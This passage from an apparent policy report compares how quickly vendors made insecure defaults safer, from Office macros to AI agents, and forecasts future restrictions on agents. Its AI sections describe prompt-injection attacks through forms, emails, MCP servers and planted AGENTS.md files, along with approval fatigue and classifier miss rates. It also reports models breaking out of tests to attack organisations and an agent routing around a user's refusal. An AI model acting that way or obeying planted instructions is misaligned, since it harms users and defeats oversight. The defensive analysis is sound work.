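A deadline gives the vendor a fixed time before the flaw becomes public. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models one party choosing the length of that period and the vendor choosing when to release the patch. In the model, a vendor left alone usually patches later than would be best for society, because customers bear much of the losses from attacks. A shorter period pushes the vendor to patch sooner. The argument is mathematical and uses no data on actual deadlines.

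The best-known practical evidence on deadlines comes from Project Zero, which gives vendors 90 days. Vendors fixed most of the flaws it reported, and their average repair time fell each year from 2019 to 2021. This is consistent with the deadline being effective, but there is no comparison group. Vendors may have become faster for other reasons, and Project Zero looks for serious flaws, which vendors would hurry to fix anyway.

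Legal pressure may also help. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, built a similar statistical model using data from the US vulnerability database, US-CERT and vendors' websites, and found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure.

### What carries over to defaults

Publicity should have some of the same effect on insecure defaults as on flaws, since it embarrasses the vendor in either case. Vendors also gave priority to severe flaws. Similarly, Microsoft acted on AutoRun once it knew how many infections involved the feature.

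A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a vendor because the researcher can publish a secret when it expires, but an insecure default is usually public from the start. Microsoft documented macros in its own manuals, so a researcher who gave the company 90 days to change the setting would have had nothing new to reveal afterward. The nearest equivalent to an undisclosed flaw is evidence that attackers are using the feature at scale, which the vendor often holds and can keep to itself.

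Changing a default can also require more work from customers than a patch does. Most of the vendor's delay in releasing a patch is engineering work, and publicity can lead the vendor to reassign engineers to it. Publicity doesn't reduce the work of rewriting customers' spreadsheets that rely on the old default.

Even if publicity had the same proportional effect on defaults, the wait could still be long. Two years after an outbreak, a vendor has roughly a 4% chance a year of changing a default. Multiplying that by 2.4 gives nearly 10% a year, which would raise the share of defaults that change over the next ten years from about a third to about six in ten. This is only an illustration, because the 4% comes from a single change.

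Classifying an insecure default as a vulnerability might carry over better, since Microsoft changed the RC4 default on existing computers after classifying it as one. If a researcher persuades the vendor or the CVE Program that a default is a vulnerability, it enters a system with identification numbers, deadlines and public counts.

### CISA's pledge

In the four main cases, the US government warned people and left the choice of default to the vendor. Its alert about macros came six years before the new default. Its AutoRun alert came three months before Microsoft announced a change, but Conficker was spreading at the same time.

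From 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA tried to influence vendors directly through a campaign called Secure by Design. In May 2024 it introduced a voluntary pledge, which 68 companies initially signed. They promised to show measurable progress on seven goals within a year. According to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, the goals include wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity), fewer default passwords and faster patching by customers.

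Two of the seven goals in CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* concern defaults. One is to reduce the use of passwords shared by every copy of a product, and turning on multi-factor authentication by default counts as progress toward the other. None of the seven goals involves switching off a risky feature, so a company could have met them all with Office macros still on.

Many companies signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge, but far fewer published results. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 companies in November 2024, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a security firm's blog post, gives 367 by July 2026. After six months, CISA's Jack Cable told The Record that about 15 reports contained concrete progress. In June 2025, after the first signers' deadline, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* linked to reports from only ten companies. That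 page is incomplete, since Sophos published a report the following month and others may have published theirs without telling CISA.

CISA does not enforce the pledge or verify that companies keep it. Cable did not plan to remove companies that failed to report, because he wanted customers to be able to see who had followed through. He expected the embarrassment of a missing report to put enough pressure on companies.

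Some signers of the pledge changed defaults. Microsoft began requiring multi-factor authentication for administrators of its cloud services in October 2024, and Snowflake, a data storage company, planned to block sign-in with a password alone by November 2025. These changes might have happened without the pledge. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of many Snowflake customers, which gave the company its own strong reason to act.

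The pledge was weaker than CISA intended. Cybersecurity Dive reported that industry executives had resisted firmer commitments and complained that the agency was overstepping its role. In April 2025, three months after Cable left, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who ran the campaign, took the Trump administration's offer to resign. The number of signers has grown by about 100 since then, so signing is evidently not much of a burden.

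In October 2026 CISA was still recovering from major cuts to its workforce (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). Lord and Zabierek have since started their own software safety organisation, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November.

### Laws on defaults

The UK has banned one insecure default, the shared factory password. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying a short list of factory passwords. The British government published a voluntary code for manufacturers in 2018, then made its main points law in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Since 29 April 2024, each consumer device that connects to a network must have a unique password or let the user choose one. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever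 is higher.

The ban took effect seven and a half years after Mirai, a longer delay than that of most vendors in the sample. But makers of cheap cameras rarely get bad press about their own brand, so the law may be the only pressure that matters to them. The rules exempt desktop and laptop computers, so they would not have applied to Windows.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, including operating systems, browsers and office programs. Manufacturers must supply these products with a secure-by-default configuration, which customers must be able to restore. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree to an exception for a product tailored to that customer. Security updates must install automatically by default where feasible, with a simple way to opt out.

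| Date | What the Cyber Resilience Act requires |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | All main duties apply, including the secure default configuration |

Fines for breaking the main duties reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

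Nobody yet knows how much effect the duty will have. The act does not ban specific features, and each manufacturer assesses the risks of its own product. A company could argue that a popular feature is secure enough with a warning, as Microsoft in effect argued about macros for two decades. Products already on the market in December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Still, the act gives regulators grounds to challenge a default before any outbreak, a power no authority had in the four main cases.

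### The European Commission and AI agents

The EU is already using a different law against companies that make AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act since 2 August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests to AI developers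 covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission says it has only requested information and is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

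The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat such incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The regulators acted within three months of the first disclosure, far faster than any legislature responded to Mirai. But the inquiry is about how the companies contain models during testing, so a finding against either company would not by itself change what an agent may do on a customer's computer without asking.

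## 2022 to 2026: AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents have made several defaults safer within weeks or months of a warning, before any attack on the scale of Melissa or WannaCry. Over the same period, some have let agents do more without asking the user, and at least one widely used product now leaves most approvals to software.

### How an agent acts

An AI agent uses the same kind of model as an ordinary chatbot, which only produces text, but the program around the model connects it to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the task is finished. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard in which small programs called MCP servers offer functions to agents.

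The program can ask the user for approval before carrying out the model's requests. Asking every time forces the user to sit and watch, which defeats much of the purpose of an agent. But without any approval step, anyone who can influence the model can use the tools too. Most vendors have chosen a default between these extremes, and they adjust it often.

### Why prompt injection resembles macros

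In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Claw Times (2026) describes one that the security company Capsule Security demonstrated against Agentforce, a Salesforce platform for building agents that deal with customers. A stranger writes instructions in a company's public enquiry form. The company's agent reads the form, looks up customer records and emails them to the stranger. Reading forms, looking up records and sending email are all part of the agent's intended work.

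Word documents could carry programs because Word stored macros in the same file as the text. A document can similarly carry instructions to a language model, which receives the user's request and the material it is working on as one run of text. Models can't reliably separate the request from the material, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, which calls this a structural problem. A vendor can patch the route that one attack took, but the next attacker can put instructions in a calendar invitation or a code comment instead.

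Malicious instructions to an AI agent are harder to block than macros. Office can detect a macro in a file and refuse to run it, and the recipient can still read the document. But any sentence an agent reads might be an instruction, so a vendor can't block them all without stopping the agent from reading. The vendor can still limit what the agent does next, for example by having it ask the user first, cutting off its network access or keeping it out of certain folders. These limits are the nearest equivalent to blocking macros by default.

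Newer models resist planted instructions much better than older ones. The Next Web cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable and attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports much lower rates by July 2026, in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models that had an automatic check on their actions, and 0.09% succeeded without the check.

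The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who tailored them to the newer models would probably succeed more often. Even at a 0.09% success rate, planted text that 100,000 agents read would work about 90 times.

The same test is evidence that settings matter as well as models. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon after the test, which could change the second figure.

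### From a name to real victims

In September 2022 the developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. At the time, the attacker was usually the chatbot's user. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or file that the model retrieves, and the user becomes the victim.

Researchers spent the next two years finding this weakness in one product after another. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs built a harmless-looking MCP server that got an AI assistant to send a user's WhatsApp history to a stranger. The attack used a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), so an approval prompt for the malicious tool would not have helped. In June 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw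 in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email. Microsoft gave it a CVE number and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The pace has not slowed since. According to Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026), four teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets ranged from Anthropic's browser extension to an agent's stored memory.

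None of these demonstrations counts as first exploitation, because they had no victims. The earliest well-documented attack with victims came on 26 August 2025, when attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool that programmers download 4.6 million times a week. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) explain in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* that the malware used Anthropic, Google and Amazon AI coding tools already on the victim's computer to look for data worth stealing.

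The malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours. Kurmi (2025) thought they might have exposed thousands of developers, while The Stack reported early on that people had downloaded them hundreds of times. Kurmi described the attack as among the first of its kind, as did Gooding and colleagues.

In the Nx attack, malware that was already running instructed the AI tools directly, so this was not a prompt injection. The malware could have stolen passwords without the tools. Safer defaults in the tools might have made the theft less thorough but would not have prevented it. Nx fits the definition of first exploitation (start point A) for agentic features, but it is weak evidence that their defaults put users at risk.

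Prompt injection against real targets is harder to date. The Next Web mentions an AI purchasing agent that attackers manipulated into approving $5 million of fraudulent orders, but it does not name the company or a source. SmarterArticles cites a July 2026 report by the security company Check Point. Its detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May and approached 1% of all the prompts it observed. This suggests that people now routinely plant instructions for AI systems to read, though some could come from researchers testing systems. The detections don't show how often an agent followed the instructions.

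In the most recent case, the company Forever Security reported on 22 October 2026 that it had found a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Programmers use AGENTS.md files to tell coding agents how to work on a project. The planted file contained instructions to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran, but couldn't work out how the file had got there. In the company's tests, similar files hijacked Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

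Fadilpašić (2026) writes in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that agents read whatever is in an AGENTS.md file. The planted file works much like a worm's autorun.inf, so the case resembles AutoRun more than macros.

No attack through AI agents has yet been as widespread or as well publicized as the outbreaks in the older cases, so there is no date for mass exploitation (start point B).

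Agents also reached outside systems in 2026 during their makers' own tests, which led to the European Commission's inquiries. The labs then tightened their test settings, such as those controlling what a model can reach. These settings protect other organisations, but customers never use them, so this report doesn't count the tightening as a change of default.

### Repairs and optional protections

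Vendors have responded to most reports of prompt injection by fixing only the reported flaw. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, had a flaw much like the one in Agentforce. Capsule Security reported it on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times. The patch took 52 days, which is typical for an ordinary flaw.

The repair did not fully stop data from leaking. During Capsule's tests, Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still left because the email went out through Outlook, which the system treated as authorised. Microsoft issued a fix within two months for another Copilot Studio attack, described on the Cloud Security Alliance's website. The researchers behind that attack concluded from their tests that Microsoft had mainly filtered out the particular text they had used.

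Vendors made other repairs without announcing them. The Next Web reports that the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that read programmers' comments and code. Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum, but none of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. People still using an older version had no easy way to learn that it was unsafe.

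Vendors still argue that some of these problems are not vulnerabilities. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack on Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, that the vendor will not fix. The vendor says the attack should already be prevented by Workspace Trust, a feature that restricts what an unfamiliar project can do. Microsoft once made a similar argument about AutoRun, though here the vendor could point to an existing protection. Microsoft did treat the Copilot Studio flaw as a vulnerability, giving it a CVE number, which Capsule called "highly unusual" for an agent-building platform.

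Several vendors offer opt-in protections as well. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits the chatbot's contact with outside systems. Cursor, an AI code editor, lets programmers write rules in plain English, such as requiring approval for every command that affects a cloud account. Claude Code lets customers add to its list of forbidden actions. Like Microsoft's 2016 policy on macros, these options help the customers who know about them.

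### Recall and Windows agents

Microsoft made an early secure-by-default change to an AI product, Recall, before it went on sale. Recall regularly takes snapshots of a PC's screen so that the user can search for something they saw earlier. It isn't an agentic feature, because it takes no actions, but it collects material that a thief would want. Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024. TechRadar's *Windows Recall will no longer be enabled by default* implies that it was originally going to be on when customers set up a new PC.

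Within weeks Microsoft reversed this, citing "a clear signal" from customers. According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, which required setting up Windows Hello, the system for signing in by face, fingerprint or PIN. On 13 June Microsoft also withdrew Recall from the general launch planned for 18 June and sent it to volunteer testers first. A company's administrators can't turn Recall on for employees, who have to do it themselves.

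Copilot Actions, the first real agent in Windows, clicks, types and scrolls through a person's apps to carry out a task. It was off by default from the start. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), published on 16 October, announced that default and said the agent would run under a separate account with limited permissions. It also named prompt injection as a risk that could lead to data theft or malware. Because Microsoft foresaw the danger and acted before release, there is no delay to measure.

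The protection was weaker once the feature was on. Only an administrator can turn it on, but the setting then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) pointed out on 18 November that agents could then read and write to personal folders, including Desktop and Downloads, without asking for further permission.

In later test versions, Windows asks the user before an agent opens these folders, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). For each agent, the user can always allow access, decide each time or never allow it. Microsoft doesn't date this change, but it first appeared in the same build as a feature that Microsoft added to the page on 5 December 2025, so it probably came within about three weeks of the Windows Latest article. Microsoft may have planned it before the article appeared.

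### Salesforce and the emails agents send

On 28 July 2025 the security company Noma reported ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that hid instructions in a customer enquiry. It had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Nudge Security's timeline shows that Salesforce changed Agentforce's defaults six weeks later, on 8 September, when it began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for its agents. Salesforce also regained control of an expired domain that was still on the approved list.

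This counts as a secure-by-default change because it restricted every customer's agents, whatever text an attacker used. It took six weeks, but it covered only web addresses, and Capsule Security later got customer data out by email.

In April 2026, after Capsule published its findings, Salesforce first pointed to optional confirmation controls, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Claw Times reports that a Salesforce spokesperson then told VentureBeat that the company had fixed the specific problem and that email actions now required human confirmation by default.

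The date Capsule first told Salesforce is not public, so the delay for this second change is unknown. The change came about eight and a half months after the ForcedLeak report, which had already shown that a form could hijack an agent. The new default may also have gaps. According to Adversa AI's undated assessment, *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, actions that customers build can send email without confirmation unless someone turns confirmation on for each action.

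### Code editors

Programmers adopted agents early, and their tools give an agent unusual power because running code is part of the job. Many people use Copilot in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. In the summer of 2025 a researcher showed that planted text could make Copilot edit a project's settings file and switch on automatic approval of its own actions (Embrace The Red, *GitHub Copilot*). MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) records that a CVE number was reserved on 9 July and published on 12 August. The GCVE catalogue entry (2025) lists no known exploitation.

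On 11 September 2025 Microsoft released a version of VS Code with several safer defaults. According to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now had to ask before editing system folders, certain configuration files or anything outside the project. VS Code also stopped connecting automatically to MCP servers the user had set up in other programs. Microsoft doesn't link these changes to the Copilot flaw, but asking before edits to sensitive files guards against the same kind of attack. The release came about two months after the CVE number was reserved.

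Microsoft went further with global auto-approval, an experimental setting that let the agent do anything without asking. It had noticed that people were turning the setting on "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Microsoft renamed the setting and did not carry over the old value, so anyone who wanted to keep it on had to turn it on again after what the company called a "deservedly scary-looking warning". In the older cases, vendors generally left risky settings in place for customers who had chosen them, but Microsoft reset this one even for users who had turned it on deliberately.

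The same release introduced a new exposure by making VS Code read a project's AGENTS.md files automatically by default. A year later, attackers used an AGENTS.md file against Forever Security's customer, though they targeted a different program.

Zed, a smaller code editor, changed its default on 17 December 2025. *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default* (Swanson, 2025) credits two reports by Aaron Portnoy of the security company Mindgard but does not give their dates. Previously, opening a project could make Zed download and run programs named in the project's settings before the user had seen what they were. Zed now opens an unfamiliar project in Restricted Mode until the user trusts it, though users can still tell Zed to trust every project. The change appeared first in a preview version, and Zed expected to release it to everyone within weeks.

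Cursor has had the same problem for longer. It is built on VS Code, whose Workspace Trust feature stops unfamiliar projects from running code, but Cursor ships with this protection off. According to Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch*, someone raised the issue publicly in November 2023, and a maintainer replied that users could turn the protection on. Imperva showed that merely viewing a file in a malicious project could run an attacker's program. It contacted Cursor but had received no answer when it published.

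Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* reported the default again in September 2025. A year later, Cursor's *Agent Security* still listed Workspace Trust as disabled by default. Cursor says restricted mode "breaks AI features" and suggests opening untrusted code in a basic text editor instead. This is a real drawback, since people use Cursor for its AI features, but Zed, also an AI code editor, restricts new projects with a single question per project.

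### The delays so far

Most of these defaults changed before any known attack on real victims, so counting from first exploitation would show no delay. The table instead counts from the first report or public warning, which gives longer delays than the method used for Office macros would.

| Default | First report or warning | Safer default | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on for new PCs | 20 May 2024 (product announced) | June 2024, before release | Under 4 weeks |
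| Windows agents active | None needed | Off from first preview, November 2025 | None |
| Windows agents open personal folders without asking | 18 November 2025 | About 5 December 2025, in test versions | About 3 weeks (estimate) |
| Agentforce contacts any web address | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Agentforce sends email without confirmation | Not public | April 2026 | Unknown; about 8½ months from the ForcedLeak report |
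| VS Code agent edits sensitive files without asking | 9 July 2025 at the latest | 11 September 2025 | At least 2 months |
| Zed runs programs named in new projects | Not public | 17 December 2025, in preview | Unknown |
| Cursor opens projects without Workspace Trust | November 2023 | None by September 2026 | At least 2 years 9 months (censored) |

The delays were short because Recall and the Windows agent had hardly any users when Microsoft changed them, so few customers could object, and the other products update often. The sample probably also misses slow cases, as the wider sample does. Cursor's case is included only because outsiders reported the same setting more than once.

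### Automatic approval becomes the default

The changes in the table mostly limit what an agent can access, such as the folders it can open and the addresses it can contact. Several vendors have moved towards asking for approval of individual actions less often.

Users choose some of this themselves. In March 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that users could turn on automatic approval of everything by typing "/yolo" into Copilot's chat in VS Code. The default did not change, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* notes that a warning appears the first time someone enables global auto-approval.

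Cursor's default is harder to determine. Version 2.0 introduced a sandbox on Macs where commands run automatically but can't use the network. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that users had approved such broad lists of commands that agents had more power than intended. In the forum post *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a user complained that the list of permitted commands no longer blocked anything inside a project.

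Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a later system called Auto-review, in which an AI classifier judges any action that can't run in the sandbox. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), an outside log of changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded in June 2026 that Auto-review had become the default. But in September, Cursor still stated that terminal commands need the user's approval by default. The two accounts conflict, and Cursor may have changed the setting, the wording or both.

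Anthropic made the clearest change. On 7 August 2026 it announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans would default to "auto mode" from 14 August. A classifier then reviews each action, blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's own systems, and allows the rest. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On 22 October Anthropic said that most other Claude apps would get the same default the following week.

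The argument for this is that people don't read the permission prompts. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's longer plans, so they evidently can say no when there is something to think about. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study and replaced one routine request with a dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

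By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had already written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

Anthropic's comparison has weaknesses. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if something went wrong, so they were probably less careful than they would be on their own projects. Anthropic acknowledges that a 97% approval rate is also what one would expect if nearly all the requests were harmless. Among sessions in real use that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people choose when to use each mode, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work. Anthropic designed the tests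 and benefits if customers let Claude work for longer.

Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for careless testers to explain fully, and it fits what happened with the macro warning in Word 97. The classifier also missed 7% of the deliberately difficult attacks from Apollo Research, even after these outside testers helped to improve it. Anthropic recommends that people review changes to critical systems themselves.

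Whether this is a looser default therefore depends on what one measures. An agent in auto mode does far more without asking, but a typical user is probably safer with it than with prompts they no longer read. A careful user who did read them might be worse off. Anthropic also prohibits some actions in auto mode. For example, the classifier should never approve sending private code or passwords to an outside destination, even at the user's request. Anyone who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Microsoft's 2022 macro block works similarly.

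Anthropic made the change the default a week after announcing it, while vendors in the four older cases took months to ship a stricter default. Few customers complain about losing a prompt, and Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic gave administrators at large companies extra time to review the change before it reached their staff.

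## Forecasting when vendors will restrict AI agents

By the end of 2028, at least one leading vendor will very probably make its agents ask for a person's approval before some kind of action that they now carry out alone. It is less likely that most leading vendors will do so, or that any of them will switch off an agentic feature for people who already use it. These are this report's own forecasts, based on how long vendors took to change insecure defaults in older software and adjusted for the ways AI agents differ.

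### Three questions with yes-or-no answers

"Restricting" an agent could mean anything from a new warning to a ban, so the forecast needs tests anyone could apply. The three questions below cover five vendors (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and close on 31 December 2028.

1. The confirmation question: will at least one of the five start requiring a person's approval, by default, for a named class of action that its agent used to carry out without asking? A class might be sending messages, spending money or deleting files.
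2. The majority question: will at least three of the five do this, even if they choose different classes?
3. The switch-off question: will at least one of the five turn off an agentic feature that was on by default, for existing users who have not chosen otherwise?

The forecast resolves yes only if the change appears in the vendor's release notes or documentation, applies to a product in general release and stays in force for at least 90 days. Approval by an automated reviewer, opt-in protections and filters against one particular attack don't count.

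Two past changes would have passed the confirmation test. In September 2025 Microsoft made the agent in VS Code ask before editing files outside the project, and in April 2026 Salesforce began requiring confirmation before its agents sent email. Microsoft's reset of automatic approval in VS Code would have failed the switch-off test, because that setting was off by default.

### Choosing the past cases

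A forecast from past cases depends on the reference class, the set of cases chosen as comparable. The table's rates and chances come from the same constant-rate model as the earlier base rates.

| Reference class | Changes per year | Chance that a given default changes within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven older defaults, more than two years after an outbreak | 0.04 | 8% |
| Four main cases, from first exploitation | 0.096 | 17% |
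| Eleven older defaults, from mass exploitation | 0.25 | 39% |
| Two cloud services (Zoom and Amazon S3) | At most 0.5 | At most 63% |
| Eleven older defaults, first two years after an outbreak | 0.67 | 74% |
| AI products since 2023 | 1.3 | 92% |

The answer runs from 8% to 92% depending on the row, a much wider spread than any disputed date produced in the older cases.

The cloud rate is based on two changes over more than four years of combined delay, nearly all of it Amazon's. The AI rate is based on five changes with known or estimated delays (Recall, folder access for Windows agents, two changes to Agentforce and one to VS Code) and one default that has not changed, Cursor's. The combined delay for all six is about 3.9 years, including about 2.8 for Cursor. Without Cursor, the AI rate would be more than three times as high.

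The AI row is the most similar to what is being forecast, but it is misleading. It measures time from a warning instead of an attack, and it includes Recall, which Microsoft changed before anyone had bought it. Only the changes to VS Code and to Agentforce's email would have passed the confirmation test. The other changes limited what a product could reach or collect, or appeared only in test versions.

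Attackers used AI agents against real victims by August 2025, but no mass outbreak has followed, so the 0.096 rate is the natural starting point. A rate of 0.25 is a reasonable upper figure in case an outbreak comes soon. These rates give a probability of 17% to 39% for one default before any adjustment.

### How AI agents differ from older software

Vendors can change an agent much faster than Microsoft could change Windows. The older vendors needed four to ten months between commitment and release, and saving that time has about the same effect as extending a two-year forecast to two and a half years. This raises the forecast range to between 21% and 46%, and the yearly rate by about a quarter.

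The other differences mostly lower it. Browsers had HTML5 as a replacement before Google restricted Flash, but nobody has an agent that reads strangers' text and is immune to planted instructions. In August 2025 Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have become much more resistant since then, though not immune. In January 2026, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) expected developers to solve sandboxing within the year. A sandbox can contain code an agent runs, but it doesn't help much when the agent's job is to read a customer's email and reply. The lack of a replacement is a bigger obstacle to switching a feature off, which would leave customers with nothing to move to, than to adding a confirmation.

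Vendors are also selling autonomy. Anthropic's March 2026 post introducing auto mode, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described the old default of asking before every file change and command as "purposefully conservative". That default was safe, but customers could not start a large task and walk away. By August, according to Anthropic, the robotics company Nuro was running research agents overnight in auto mode and reviewing the results in the morning. A confirmation prompt would stop that work until someone woke up. Businesses relied on macros in a similar way.

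Competition probably pushes weakly in the same direction. Less than a week after Anthropic's change took effect, OpenAI retired a setting in its coding agent, Codex, that asked for approval before every command that changed anything, even inside the sandbox (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*). OpenAI also removed a shortcut called "full-auto" in the same round of changes, so it was not simply loosening its controls. Codex can also send approval requests to a second AI agent instead of a person. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

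A vendor might also withdraw a restriction within 90 days, as Microsoft did with the 2022 macro block. Rollbacks were rare in the other cases, so this lowers the rate by only about a tenth.

### Approval fatigue

The largest adjustment to the forecast about confirmation prompts is for approval fatigue, the tendency of users to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. If people stop reading the prompts, a vendor annoys its customers and gains little security.

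The best measurement is Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or mishandled files. Inadequate user review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, 31 involved prompts that told the user too little, and some involved both. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

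These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm. They do explain that people choose it because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in one session.

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. One of them refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Many prompts also give users little information to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products just ask whether to allow the action.

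In that May 2026 comparison, only one approach promised both few interruptions and good security. It screened each action for risk and asked only about the dangerous ones. The comparison listed this approach as academic, with no product using it, but Anthropic already had a version in preview and made it the default three months later.

Vendors largely agree that approval fatigue weakens human review of AI agents' actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises what several of them told a US government consultation. Microsoft wanted only higher-impact or uncertain actions to go to a person, while Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, identified approval fatigue as a core weakness. Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to exploit it on purpose, by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

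Customers are also asking for fewer confirmation prompts. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a June 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT asked for confirmation every time it updated a page in Notion, a note-taking program. The user always approved, and wanted to keep confirmation only for destructive actions.

Fatigue is a reason not to ask users to confirm everything, but a much weaker reason not to ask about a few serious actions. The Notion user, Microsoft and *Let the Agent Do It?* all favoured some version of asking only about serious actions. Claude Code users often reject Claude's longer plans, so people do pay attention to some requests. The most likely new restriction is therefore a narrow confirmation, for example before an agent deletes a database, which would be enough for the confirmation question to resolve yes.

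### The adjusted rates

The next table turns these differences into multipliers for the yearly rate. The speed multiplier comes from the calculation above. The others are judgements and could easily be off by a third either way.

| Difference from older software | Multiplier for requiring confirmation | Multiplier for switching a feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors can ship a change within days | 1.25 | 1.25 |
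| No safer replacement exists | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Autonomy is what vendors sell | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Rivals may loosen | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Users tire of approving actions | 0.6 | 1 |
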